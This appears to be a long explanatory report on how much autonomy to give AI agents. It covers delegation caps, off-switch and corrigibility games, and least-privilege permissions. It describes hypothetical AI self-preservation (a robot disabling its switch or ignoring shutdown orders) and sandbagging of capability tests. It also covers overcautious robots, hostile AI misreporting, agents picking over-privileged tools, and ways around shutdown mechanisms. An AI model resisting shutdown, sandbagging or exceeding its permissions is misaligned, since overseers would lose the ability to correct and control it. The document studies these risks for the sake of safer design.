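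Human review is therefore most valuable for the few actions with a high L. Anthropic used a model to classify its models' actions for business customers and other developers, and estimated that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The share will be higher in some jobs. At 0.8%, reviewing 1,000 actions for 30 seconds each costs $500, while reviewing only the eight irreversible ones for ten minutes each costs $80 and gives the reviewer time to find out what each one would do. Anthropic likewise advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

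Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy an action should have, and they fit the formula well. The action's consequences and reversibility determine L. Exposure to attackers raises q. The value of d depends on whether a person can verify the action and has time to do so.

People should also decide questions that depend on what they want. The automated check typically erred by misjudging what the user had consented to, and the user knows better than any model what "clean up" was supposed to include. Anthropic's testers lacked this knowledge because the work was not their own. Choosing between plans also makes good use of what the user knows, and one decision about a plan can replace many decisions about single commands.

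A company can measure its own d as Anthropic did, by occasionally replacing a request with one that looks dangerous but does nothing. These tests would also give reviewers practice, which they will need if they see only eight requests in every 1,000 actions. The company should tell reviewers that some requests are tests, because Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system whose failure rate has been artificially raised.

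## How much freedom should a designer grant?

Reviewing a machine's actions one at a time takes a lot of time, and people often do it badly. A designer can instead decide in advance which actions the machine may take and let it choose freely among them. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the late 1970s, when Bengt Holmström wrote a doctoral thesis on delegation. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) describes the basic tradeoff: a delegate with more options can use what it knows to find a better one, but it can also use them to pursue its own objectives.

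The delegate in this literature is usually a person, such as a manager who favours larger investments than head office does. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the standard model to AI. The model fits a machine if its choices are consistent enough to look like those of someone with a particular aim, whether or not the machine wants anything.

### The best cap on a biased delegate

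Suppose an AI agent buys computing time for a company. Each job needs an amount θ (theta), which only the agent can see. This amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $10,000. The agent buys an amount *a*.

- The company loses (a − θ)² on each job, so an error twice as large costs four times as much.
- The agent picks the permitted amount closest to θ + b, where b is its bias. With b = 0.1, it would like to spend $1,000 more than each job needs.
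- The company cannot pay the agent to behave differently. It can only decide which amounts to permit.

With full freedom, the agent always buys θ + b and the company loses b². With no freedom, the company fixes the amount at 1/2, the average need, and loses 1/12 (about 0.0833), which is the variance of θ.

Between these extremes, the company can set a cap c. The agent then buys θ + b or c, whichever is smaller. A minimum would not help, since it could only raise purchases that are already too large. The cap makes a difference when θ is above c − b, so for a cap of at least b the expected loss is

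L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1,

which works out as

L(c) = b²c + (1 − c)³/3 − (2/3)b³.

Raising the cap slightly changes the loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This is zero when

c = 1 − b,

and substituting that cap into L(c) gives a loss of

b² − (4/3)b³.

The result holds for b up to 1/2. Above that, the company should fix the amount at 1/2.

The right cap is 1 − b because it equals the average need of the jobs it constrains, which are those that need between 1 − 2b and 1. When the agent hits the cap, it therefore buys the best single amount for that group of jobs.

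| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the best cap | Loss with no freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

When b = 0.1, delegating provides most of the gain, and the cap reduces the remaining loss by 13%. When b = 0.4, full freedom causes almost twice the loss of no freedom, and limited freedom causes less than either. But the cap then leaves the agent little freedom, so the loss is only 10% lower than with a fixed amount. The agent adjusts its purchase only for jobs that need less than $2,000 and spends $6,000 on everything else. The cap is most valuable when b is about 0.29, where full freedom and no freedom are equally bad and the cap cuts the loss by 38%.

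The model assumes that overspending and underspending by the same amount are equally harmful, which is often wrong. If overspending does k times as much harm, the same calculation gives a best cap of 1 − b√k, as long as this is at least b. With b = 0.1 and k = 4, the cap falls from 0.9 to 0.8. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly advises stricter controls for tasks with irreversible effects, such as financial trades, than for drafting an email.

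### The same machine in a different job

How much bias a company can tolerate depends on how much the agent's knowledge is worth. If jobs' needs are spread evenly over a range of width w, spending a fixed amount loses w²/12, and a cap does better only if b is less than w/2. An agent with b = 0.1 is well worth using when jobs need anything from nothing to $10,000. But if every job needs between $4,500 and $5,500, the company should spend $5,000 each time, which loses 0.0008 per job, compared with 0.0100 if the agent decides freely.

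Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove more generally that handing an agent every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, whereas handing it a particular type of decision can be worthwhile despite considerable misalignment. This is because, as in the example of computing time, there are always some decisions where the agent's bias does more harm than its knowledge does good. People already delegate particular types of decision when they use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay.

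Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's *reach*, the range of actions and problems it has access to. A more capable agent may face decisions that its principal never would have, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, so its record on the principal's usual decisions covers only some of the decisions it will make.

### When the permitted actions should form an interval

A cap leaves the agent an unbroken range of permitted actions, which economists call an interval. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), Holmström worked out when a single interval is best and showed that the agent should get more discretion as its preferences move closer to the principal's. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gave more general conditions for an interval to be best and showed that they hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

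A designer can do better by forbidding the middle of the range when a delegate responds too weakly to circumstances. Suppose an agent rates the urgency of support requests from 0 to 1 and stays close to the middle, choosing 0.4 + 0.2θ when the true urgency is θ. Its ratings are right on average, but it rates the least urgent request 0.4 and the most urgent 0.6. With full freedom the loss is 0.0533, and restricting the agent to any single interval does not reduce it. If the company permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the agent can no longer stay near the middle. It chooses 0.75 whenever θ is above 1/2, and the loss falls to 0.0208.

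### Delegating or asking for advice

The company could also keep the decision and ask the agent what to buy. Dessein (2002) compared these two arrangements. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) summarises the result: delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

The computing example shows how close. If the company believed exact figures, an agent with b = 0.1 would add $1,000 to each, so the company would stop believing them. In the model of advice by Crawford and Sobel (1982), only vaguer messages remain credible. Suppose the agent reports each job as either "small" or "large", and the company buys the average need of that group. If x is the boundary between the groups, the company buys x/2 for small jobs and (1 + x)/2 for large ones. The agent reports honestly only if it is indifferent between the two at the boundary, so x + b has to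 lie halfway between those amounts. This gives

x = 1/2 − 2b = 0.3.

The company spends $1,500 on small jobs and $6,500 on large ones, and its loss is 0.0308, three times the loss from full freedom. A more detailed set of messages would not be credible at this bias. Once the bias b reaches 0.25, no message is credible, so asking for advice has the same result as giving no freedom.

Full freedom is better than advice when the bias b is below about 0.29, and worse above that. A cap is better than both for any b below 1/2.

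This comparison depends on the agent distorting its reports to get its way. A person might do that, but a machine may report θ accurately and still buy too much, for instance because someone set its purchasing rule badly. In that case the company should use the agent's report but buy the computing time itself, unless that takes too long. The company could tell which kind of agent it has by comparing the agent's past reports with what the jobs actually used.

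### Limits when nobody knows what is likely

The best cap depends on how often each state occurs, which a company may not know when it uses an agent for something new. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the principal knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1. It examines which rule has the lowest worst-case loss, meaning the expected loss in whichever state is worst for that rule.

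If the rule is fixed, the best choice is either full freedom or none. Full freedom has a worst-case loss of b². Fixing the action at 1/2 has a worst-case loss of 1/4, which occurs when θ is 0 or 1. No partial restriction has a smaller worst-case loss than both. If a rule permits even one action that the agent would ideally choose in some state, the agent chooses it in that state and the principal loses b². Full freedom is therefore best for b up to 1/2, and no freedom is best above that.

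For b up to 1/2, a cap of 1 − b has the same worst-case loss as no cap, b². But the capped agent causes a smaller loss in some states and a larger loss in none, so the designer still has reason to keep the cap.

He and colleagues show that a principal can do better by choosing the limits at random. In their example b = 1/2, so every fixed rule has a worst-case loss of at least 1/4. The principal instead fixes the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/3 lets the agent choose any action from 1/2 to 1.

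| State θ | Loss if the action is fixed at 1/4 | Loss if the agent chooses from 1/2 to 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The worst-case loss falls from 1/4 to 3/16 because the two options do badly in different states.

The best possible rule is more elaborate. It has a *default* action that is always available, a *gap* of forbidden actions just above it, and sometimes a range of discretion above the gap, with randomly chosen ends. The default is

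a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and the worst-case loss is a₀². For b = 1/2, the default is 0.408, the gap runs to at least 0.592, and the worst-case loss is 0.1665.

The gap keeps the agent at the default when θ is low. At θ = 0 the agent prefers 0.5, so it would choose 0.45 over the default of 0.408 if 0.45 were available. With the gap, the nearest alternative is 0.592, which is no closer to 0.5 than the default is. As θ rises, the agent's preferred action rises too, and eventually the agent chooses an action above the gap. He and colleagues compare this to a university dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer, and allows a much higher range for an exceptional candidate.

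Despite this guarantee, the simple mixture in the table loses 0.160 on average if all states are equally likely, almost twice as much as fixing the action at 1/2. The guarantee also holds only on average over the random draw. A company that makes the decision only once could draw the fixed action, meet θ = 1 and lose 9/16. Randomising also helps very little when the bias is small. At b = 0.1, even the best rule lowers the worst-case loss by only about 0.01%. The method is mainly useful for repeated decisions by an agent with a large bias, and only until the company has enough records to estimate how often each state occurs.

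### When the bias is unknown

Designers rarely know a machine's bias. Bergemann and colleagues show that if the possible biases have mean m and variance σ², the best cap is

1 − √(m² + σ²),

provided that no possible bias exceeds it. Suppose a company thinks its agent is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.4. The mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.04, so the best cap is 0.72, compared with 0.8 for an agent whose bias is known to be 0.2. The expected loss is 0.0436. If the company could find out the bias before choosing the cap, it would lose 0.0373 on average, so research into what the agent is actually aiming at has a value that the company can calculate. A company that knows neither the bias nor how often each state occurs, but does know an upper limit on the bias, can use He and colleagues' random rule for that upper limit. They prove that it still gives the lowest worst-case loss.

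Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, the company gains nothing by asking agents how biased they are. One cap for every agent does at least as well as any menu of limits based on their answers. The company would want to set tighter limits for more biased agents, so those agents would report a small bias to avoid them.

AI companies do make permissions depend on tests of capability. A capable system can *sandbag*, which means deliberately doing badly in a test, but an incapable one cannot fake a skill it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues find that the value of testing depends on how bias changes with capability:

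- If more capable systems are less biased, testing works as well as knowing the truth. The best systems earn the loosest caps and have no reason to hide their ability.
- If more capable systems are more biased, testing achieves nothing. The company would want to give the best systems tighter caps, and they could avoid this by doing badly in the test.

A constant upward bias is also a fairly mild form of misalignment. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that is either on the designer's side or trying to do as much harm as possible. The AI advises a hospital on whom to treat, and the designer decides which facts about patients it can see. Suppose that 30% of patients need the treatment and the hospital will accept mistreating at most 10% of all patients. The designer should then give the AI only information that singles out 10% of patients. A hostile AI can get those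 patients treated wrongly, but not the other 90%. To justify treating that larger group, it would have to report that at least half of them need the treatment. That would be at least 45% of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 30% need it.

The protection is weaker when the hospital's own data are less decisive. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the AI can divide patients into groups of 40% and 60%. It can falsely report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment. This matches the known total of 40%, so the hospital treats the entire larger group, though it may be that none of them need it.

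Limiting the information in this way lowers the possible benefit as much as the possible harm, at least when the hospital's data are decisive. A designer who weighs only the odds should therefore give the AI all the useful information if it is more likely to be friendly, and none if it is more likely to be hostile. A 10% limit makes sense for a hospital that has a separate reason to keep harm below that level.

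### When the errors are random

Machines also make errors with no consistent direction. Suppose the purchasing agent is equally likely to buy 0.4 too much or 0.4 too little. Full freedom results in a loss of 0.16, just as it does with a bias of 0.4. The best limits are now a cap of 0.6 and a minimum of 0.4, and the loss is again 0.0747. A designer therefore needs limits on both sides when the error is random, but only on one side when the bias is known.

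Bias and random error also have different remedies. If the company averages four independent estimates, the variance of the random error falls by three-quarters, but the bias stays the same. The estimates have to be independent, and four copies of one model may all make the same mistake. To find out which problem it has, the company can compare past purchases with what the jobs needed. The average error estimates the bias, and the spread around that average measures the random error.

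A cap helps most against rare, very large errors. Suppose an unbiased agent is exactly right in 999 of 1,000 jobs, but in the other it misplaces a decimal point and buys 10 units ($100,000). Its average loss is about 0.090 per job, which is worse than giving it no freedom. A cap of 1 reduces this to about 0.0003 and never blocks a correct purchase, because no job needs more than 1. Knight Capital's unused $2 million limit would have worked similarly. A designer can set such a limit by knowing what the company could never want, without knowing the machine's bias.

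### Actions with many dimensions

In the model, there is only one number to limit, whereas an AI agent can send messages, change files and sign contracts. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. A spending cap is easy to set, but it does not determine which platforms the agent may use, what it may tell customers or whether it may hire other agents.

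Limiting one dimension can also shift the problem to another. For example, an agent with a cap on its total spending can still sign a contract that creates costs later, and the 1 − b formula does not cover this.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes limiting an agent's freedom with a "delegation envelope". An action is inside the envelope only if it meets four conditions, which concern the meaning of the request, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's rules. The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks at its edge. Outside it, the agent refers the matter to someone else or does nothing. Software often has to estimate whether an action meets the conditions, so it needs more certainty when the possible harm is greater.

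The envelope covers far more kinds of action than a cap, but there is no formula for its best size. Someone still has to choose how much certainty to require for each kind of action.

### Who sets the limits

Economists often recommend other remedies for a biased delegate, including better incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these may not work on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they operate at great speed and scale. That makes it more important to limit the actions available to them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the aim as delegating as much economic action as is safe, rather than giving machines as much discretion as possible.

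Unlike employers, developers can change the rewards that shape an AI system's behaviour. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weaker but more trusted AI that oversees a stronger agent on a person's behalf and knows that agent's bias. The overseer can approve or reject the agent's involvement, set the range of permitted actions, or set the agent's rewards. The paper's formulas give the person's loss when the overseer itself has a bias of 0.1.

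| Overseer's power | Agent with no bias | Agent with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Set the permitted range | 0.0027 | 0.0633 |
| Set the rewards | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

A more powerful overseer is better at correcting a biased agent, but it also passes its own bias on to an unbiased one. The designer should therefore give the overseer more power when the agent is likely to be biased, and less when the overseer is. Bergemann and colleagues call their setting "certainly oversimplified", and the biases of real systems are not known values such as 0.1 and 0.3.

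An organisation that uses an AI system often sets only some of the system's limits. Park calls this "stacked delegation". The vendor trains the model to favour certain recommendations, and customers can adjust its behaviour only within the bounds that training leaves. Park compared one open model before and after this training and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. A vendor with many customers has to choose limits without knowing each one's needs, so its limits will be too tight for some and too loose for others. A customer can add tighter limits of its own, but it cannot loosen the vendor's limits with better prompts and may have to choose another vendor if they are too tight.

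## When should the machine defer to a person?

Caps and lists of permitted actions limit a machine from outside. A designer can also build a machine that decides for itself when to act, when to ask and when to obey. Such a machine has to let people overrule it, but a fixed goal can lead it to resist. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even though nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation.

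### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one robot, one person and one possible action. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.
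- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a faultless person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is better because the person knows whether the action is good and the robot does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless person is never worse than acting at once or not acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

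This works only if the robot treats a press of the switch as evidence about what the person wants. Suppose it instead takes the average value of 2 as a fact and expects someone to press the switch at random 40% of the time. Waiting then seems worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 it expects from acting, so the robot acts at once.

### When the person makes mistakes

If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth

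0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than the 2 from acting at once only if e is below 0.4. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to people who err at different rates on good and bad actions. Real reviewers err mostly in one direction. If a person approved 86.4% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and rejected 3% of good ones, waiting would be worth about 2.4, barely more than acting.

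Asking also has a cost, c. If a good action gains G with probability p and a bad one loses L, asking is better than acting when

(1 − p)(1 − e)L − peG > c.

The first term is the loss the person prevents, and the second is the value of the good actions the person wrongly stops. If the person makes no mistakes, this becomes (1 − p)L > c, which is the earlier rule that a machine should act alone only if r < a/C. The table uses G = 10.

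| Situation | Chance the action is good | Loss if it is bad | Person's error rate | Gain from asking, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, fallible person | 60% | 10 | 10% | 3.0 |
| More confident machine | 99% | 10 | 10% | −0.9 |
| Confident machine, worse mistake | 99% | 500 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Less reliable person | 60% | 10 | 50% | −1.0 |

A machine that is 99% sure should still ask a person before taking an action that could do great harm, even though the person is wrong more often than the machine.

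### What each side knows

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant, but in practice the machine often knows things the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

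| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person must decide from the version alone. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking, which loses at most 1, and asks only about new code. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person would allow only the two good combinations, and the average would be 2.

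Garber and colleagues prove that if either the machine or the person knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make it best for the machine to ask less often, so a designer cannot rely on better information alone to make a machine more deferential.

A request for permission can itself be informative. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a partly collapsed shelf bracket that its operator cannot see. Taking an item from this shelf is worth −840 on average, compared with +430 if the shelf is sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden hazard, so they would value the action at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and approve it. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot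 that expects approval anyway goes ahead without asking.

The operator would stop the robot when it asked if they both understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard. A robot that asked about every shelf could not warn the operator by asking.

### Why a robot might disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. Suppose a passenger tells a driverless car each morning which of two roads to take. The passenger prefers the quiet road but names the other one 20% of the time. An obedient car takes the quiet road on 80% of mornings. A car that works out the preference from past orders can eventually take the quiet road every morning, by disobeying one order in five.

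Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has a correct model of the person and infers their preferences optimally, acting on those preferences works at least as well on average as obeying. It works better unless the person always gives the best order. When the person makes more mistakes, the robot has more room to improve on their orders, but it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what they want.

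How often the robot obeys depends partly on how it makes the inference:

- *Maximum likelihood* picks the preferences that would make the orders so far most likely.
- *Maximum a posteriori* starts with assumptions about what people tend to want, and picks the single most probable set of preferences after taking the orders into account.
- The *posterior mean* averages all the possible preferences, weighted by their probability.

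The posterior mean gives the best results when the model is correct. But a robot using either of the methods with starting assumptions can overrule even the person's first order if those assumptions are strong enough. A maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order as long as some possible preferences would make it the best one. Misjudging how error-prone the person is doesn't change what this robot does, because the mistake scales all its estimates by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. But a robot that uses the posterior mean gives the person's orders too little weight if it overestimates their error rate.

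### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

Suppose the passenger sometimes chooses the busy road to drop a child at school. If the car's model includes only noise and journey time, it will treat those orders as mistakes. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked something the person cared about obeyed too little, and some did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that followed every order. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many factors in the model rather than too few.

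Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it been the first. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good model nearly always would, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, the trial helped when the model was incomplete and did no lasting harm when it was complete. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a safeguard against some kinds of modelling error leaves the robot hard to correct when it makes other kinds. For example, if the trial took place during the school holidays, the car could not check its model of the school run.

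Even a complete list of possible preferences may not be enough. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. At one point shape A needs a block at the side, while shape B can take one at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person picks at random among the moves that suit the shape, so a block at the side is twice as likely if the person wants A. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, it rises to

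2b / (1 + b).

This is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3. A robot that starts more than two-thirds sure of B therefore builds B whichever of the two moves the person makes. The solution is to have the robot treat the person's moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. This works only if the person can make moves that distinguish the two shapes. A button meaning "wrong shape" would be simpler, if the robot obeyed it.

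Milli and colleagues favour robots that err towards obedience, at least for now, because any model of something as complex as human preferences is almost certain to contain mistakes. They warn that the advantage of autonomy can easily turn into a loss. A robot that obeys a bad order does no worse than the person's own decision, but the harm from wrongly overruling a good order has no such limit.

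This argument is strongest for orders to stop. An order to act may itself be dangerous. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) gives the example of someone asking a household robot to carry boiling oil near children. The paper's simulated robots can also refuse, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. Blocking compliance with high-risk commands eliminated unsafe compliance, but training methods designed for safety also made the robots more likely to be too cautious. People who rated written scenarios most trusted robots that offered an alternative when they refused, such as fetching a dolly for a crate too heavy to lift.

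### Does deference survive confidence?

The main objection to deference based on uncertainty is that the reason to defer disappears as the machine becomes confident. When the possible gain and loss are equal, asking is worthwhile only if the person's error rate, e, is below 1 − p, where p is the machine's confidence that it is right. A machine that is 60% sure should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but a machine that is 99.9% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 0.1% of the time. Little is lost if the machine's confidence is justified, but if it isn't, the person loses control when it is needed.

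Carey illustrates the second case with a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In 10% of cases, a misplaced sign makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot is still unsure whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both are better than 1, so it ignores the person's orders, including an order to shut down. In 5% of cases this leads to a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the robot does more harm than good overall.

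If the programmers instead force the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that starts on the risky one. The average result is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This safeguard fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified part of the system, which is easier to get right than a whole model of human preferences.

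A machine that expects to become confident later may also have a reason to resist being switched off now. In the original example, suppose the robot could disable its switch, learn without any loss whether the action is good, and then decide. That would be worth 6, compared with 6 − 10e from waiting for a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could create this incentive.

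Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, regards this problem as fatal to the approach. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, disagrees. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports their exchange. Russell replies that a machine could become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. Otherwise it would act cautiously and ask permission, even before continuing to observe, if observing might do harm. He adds that if a machine slightly misunderstood what people want but still gave them 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably be much better off than through their own efforts.

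Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops asking once it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule people can currently write would settle on something far from what they want. Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

Russell's 99.9% figure depends on the error being small, which is the point in dispute. In Carey's example, one misplaced sign is enough, and designers cannot be sure they have included everything people care about. Uncertainty about preferences is therefore a good reason for a machine to ask, but a poor substitute for a stop button that works whatever the machine has concluded.

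### Asking too rarely and too often

An overconfident or underconfident machine asks a person at the wrong times. Suppose an action gains or loses 10, and the person asked to approve it errs 10% of the time. If the machine is 99% sure of success but the true chance is 60%, it acts and gains 2 on average, though asking would have gained 5 − c, where c is the loss from asking. If it is only 60% sure but the true chance is 99%, it asks and gains 8.9 − c, though acting would have gained 9.8.

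Asking too rarely therefore loses 3 − c, and asking too often loses 0.9 + c. These losses are equal when c, the loss from asking one question, is about 1. If both mistakes are equally common, the designer should prefer a machine that asks too often when c is below this value and one that asks too rarely when c is above it. But e also rises as earlier requests tire the person.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. Each question is easy to answer correctly, but the robot asks so many that it is practically useless. It could ask fewer questions by asking about long plans, but people are more likely to misjudge those.

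Whether a robot should defer also depends on which answers the person can give. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds to be useful, and the person can only approve an action or order a shutdown. If the person orders a shutdown in the first round, they may only be rejecting that proposal, so the robot has a reason to stay on and propose something better. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which lets the person ask for a different proposal. An order to shut down then means that nothing the robot could do is worthwhile.

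If someone specifies what counts as harm, machines can learn when to ask for guidance. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained a simulated agent to cross a grid where lava had appeared after it learned its route. The agent could act or ask, and a simulated supervisor could trust it or step in. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and stepping in. At first, the agent asked and the supervisor stepped in about half the time each, and about 15% of moves were unsafe. After training, intervention fell to 28% and the unsafe moves stopped, even though the supervisor corrected the agent by choosing safe moves at random. In a second test, language models played both roles on office and household tasks. These results are limited evidence about human supervisors, who may not know which moves are safe.

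To decide whether a question is worth asking, a machine needs to estimate every term in the inequality. It can check whether its p is calibrated by comparing its past confidence with its results. L depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. To estimate e, it needs data on how often people have answered similar questions correctly and on whether the person being asked has information the machine lacks.

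A machine with poor estimates will not detect when it should ask a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and that developers build in mechanisms that make agents pause for human input. The machine can decide when else to ask.

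## How are limits built into a machine?

A stop button has to be separate from the software that makes the machine's decisions, so that it works no matter what the software decides. The same is true of most other limits. Designers can restrict what a machine can access, where and when it runs, which action it takes next, and the total resources it uses. They can also write a limit into the machine's objective, but that limit holds only if the machine pursues the objective correctly. A limit written only in a prompt has no separate mechanism to enforce it.

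### Permissions and isolated environments

The basic rule for access is *least privilege*. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An agent that summarises invoices, for example, needs permission to read them but not to pay them. Least privilege limits the damage mistakes can do, though it does not make them rarer. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege.

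The paper lists eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces for students of computer security. Two of the others are also important for autonomous machines:

- *Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses anything nobody has explicitly permitted. If a designer forgets a permission, the machine gets stuck and someone soon notices. If the designer instead lists forbidden actions and forgets one, normal use may never reveal the gap.
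- *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access every time, because an earlier approval may be out of date.

An isolated environment, or *sandbox*, limits an agent's access by leaving out resources such as a network connection. An agent on a virtual computer with no network connection cannot send a customer list to anyone, as long as the software that separates the virtual computer from the real one has no flaws. But it also cannot look up documentation or download a program it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder define a less restrictive option, *confinement*, in which a borrowed program can read data but cannot release it.

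Permissions can be much more precise than allowing or denying access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to five things: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, what the agent may enter into it (such as a recipient or an amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Safin and Balta recommend building such restrictions into the tool itself, which they call *tool fencing*. For example, a tool that updates case records can reject changes to fields that only staff may fill in, even if the agent has misunderstood its instructions.

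Such enforcement is useful because agents do not reliably restrain themselves. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites tests in which AI models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure.

The least set of privileges for a task can be hard to identify. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task may have several such sets. Suppose an agent can deliver a report either by emailing it or by saving it in a shared folder. It needs permission for only one of these, and which is less risky depends on whether the company worries more about leaks or overwritten files. Ranking permissions by level does not solve the problem if the levels are too broad. Microsoft's scale, for example, gives the same level to one permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses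 where software can request a service) and another that reaches 355.

*PRISM* (2026) looks for the tools an agent needs by taking tools away and measuring how much the agent's chance of success falls. The resulting restrictions cut the permissions for each role by 78.3% and reduced the reach of possible damage from 100% to 15.9%. The agents completed 78.2% of their tasks, but that figure alone does not show how much the restrictions lowered the completion rate, because agents fail some tasks even with every tool available.

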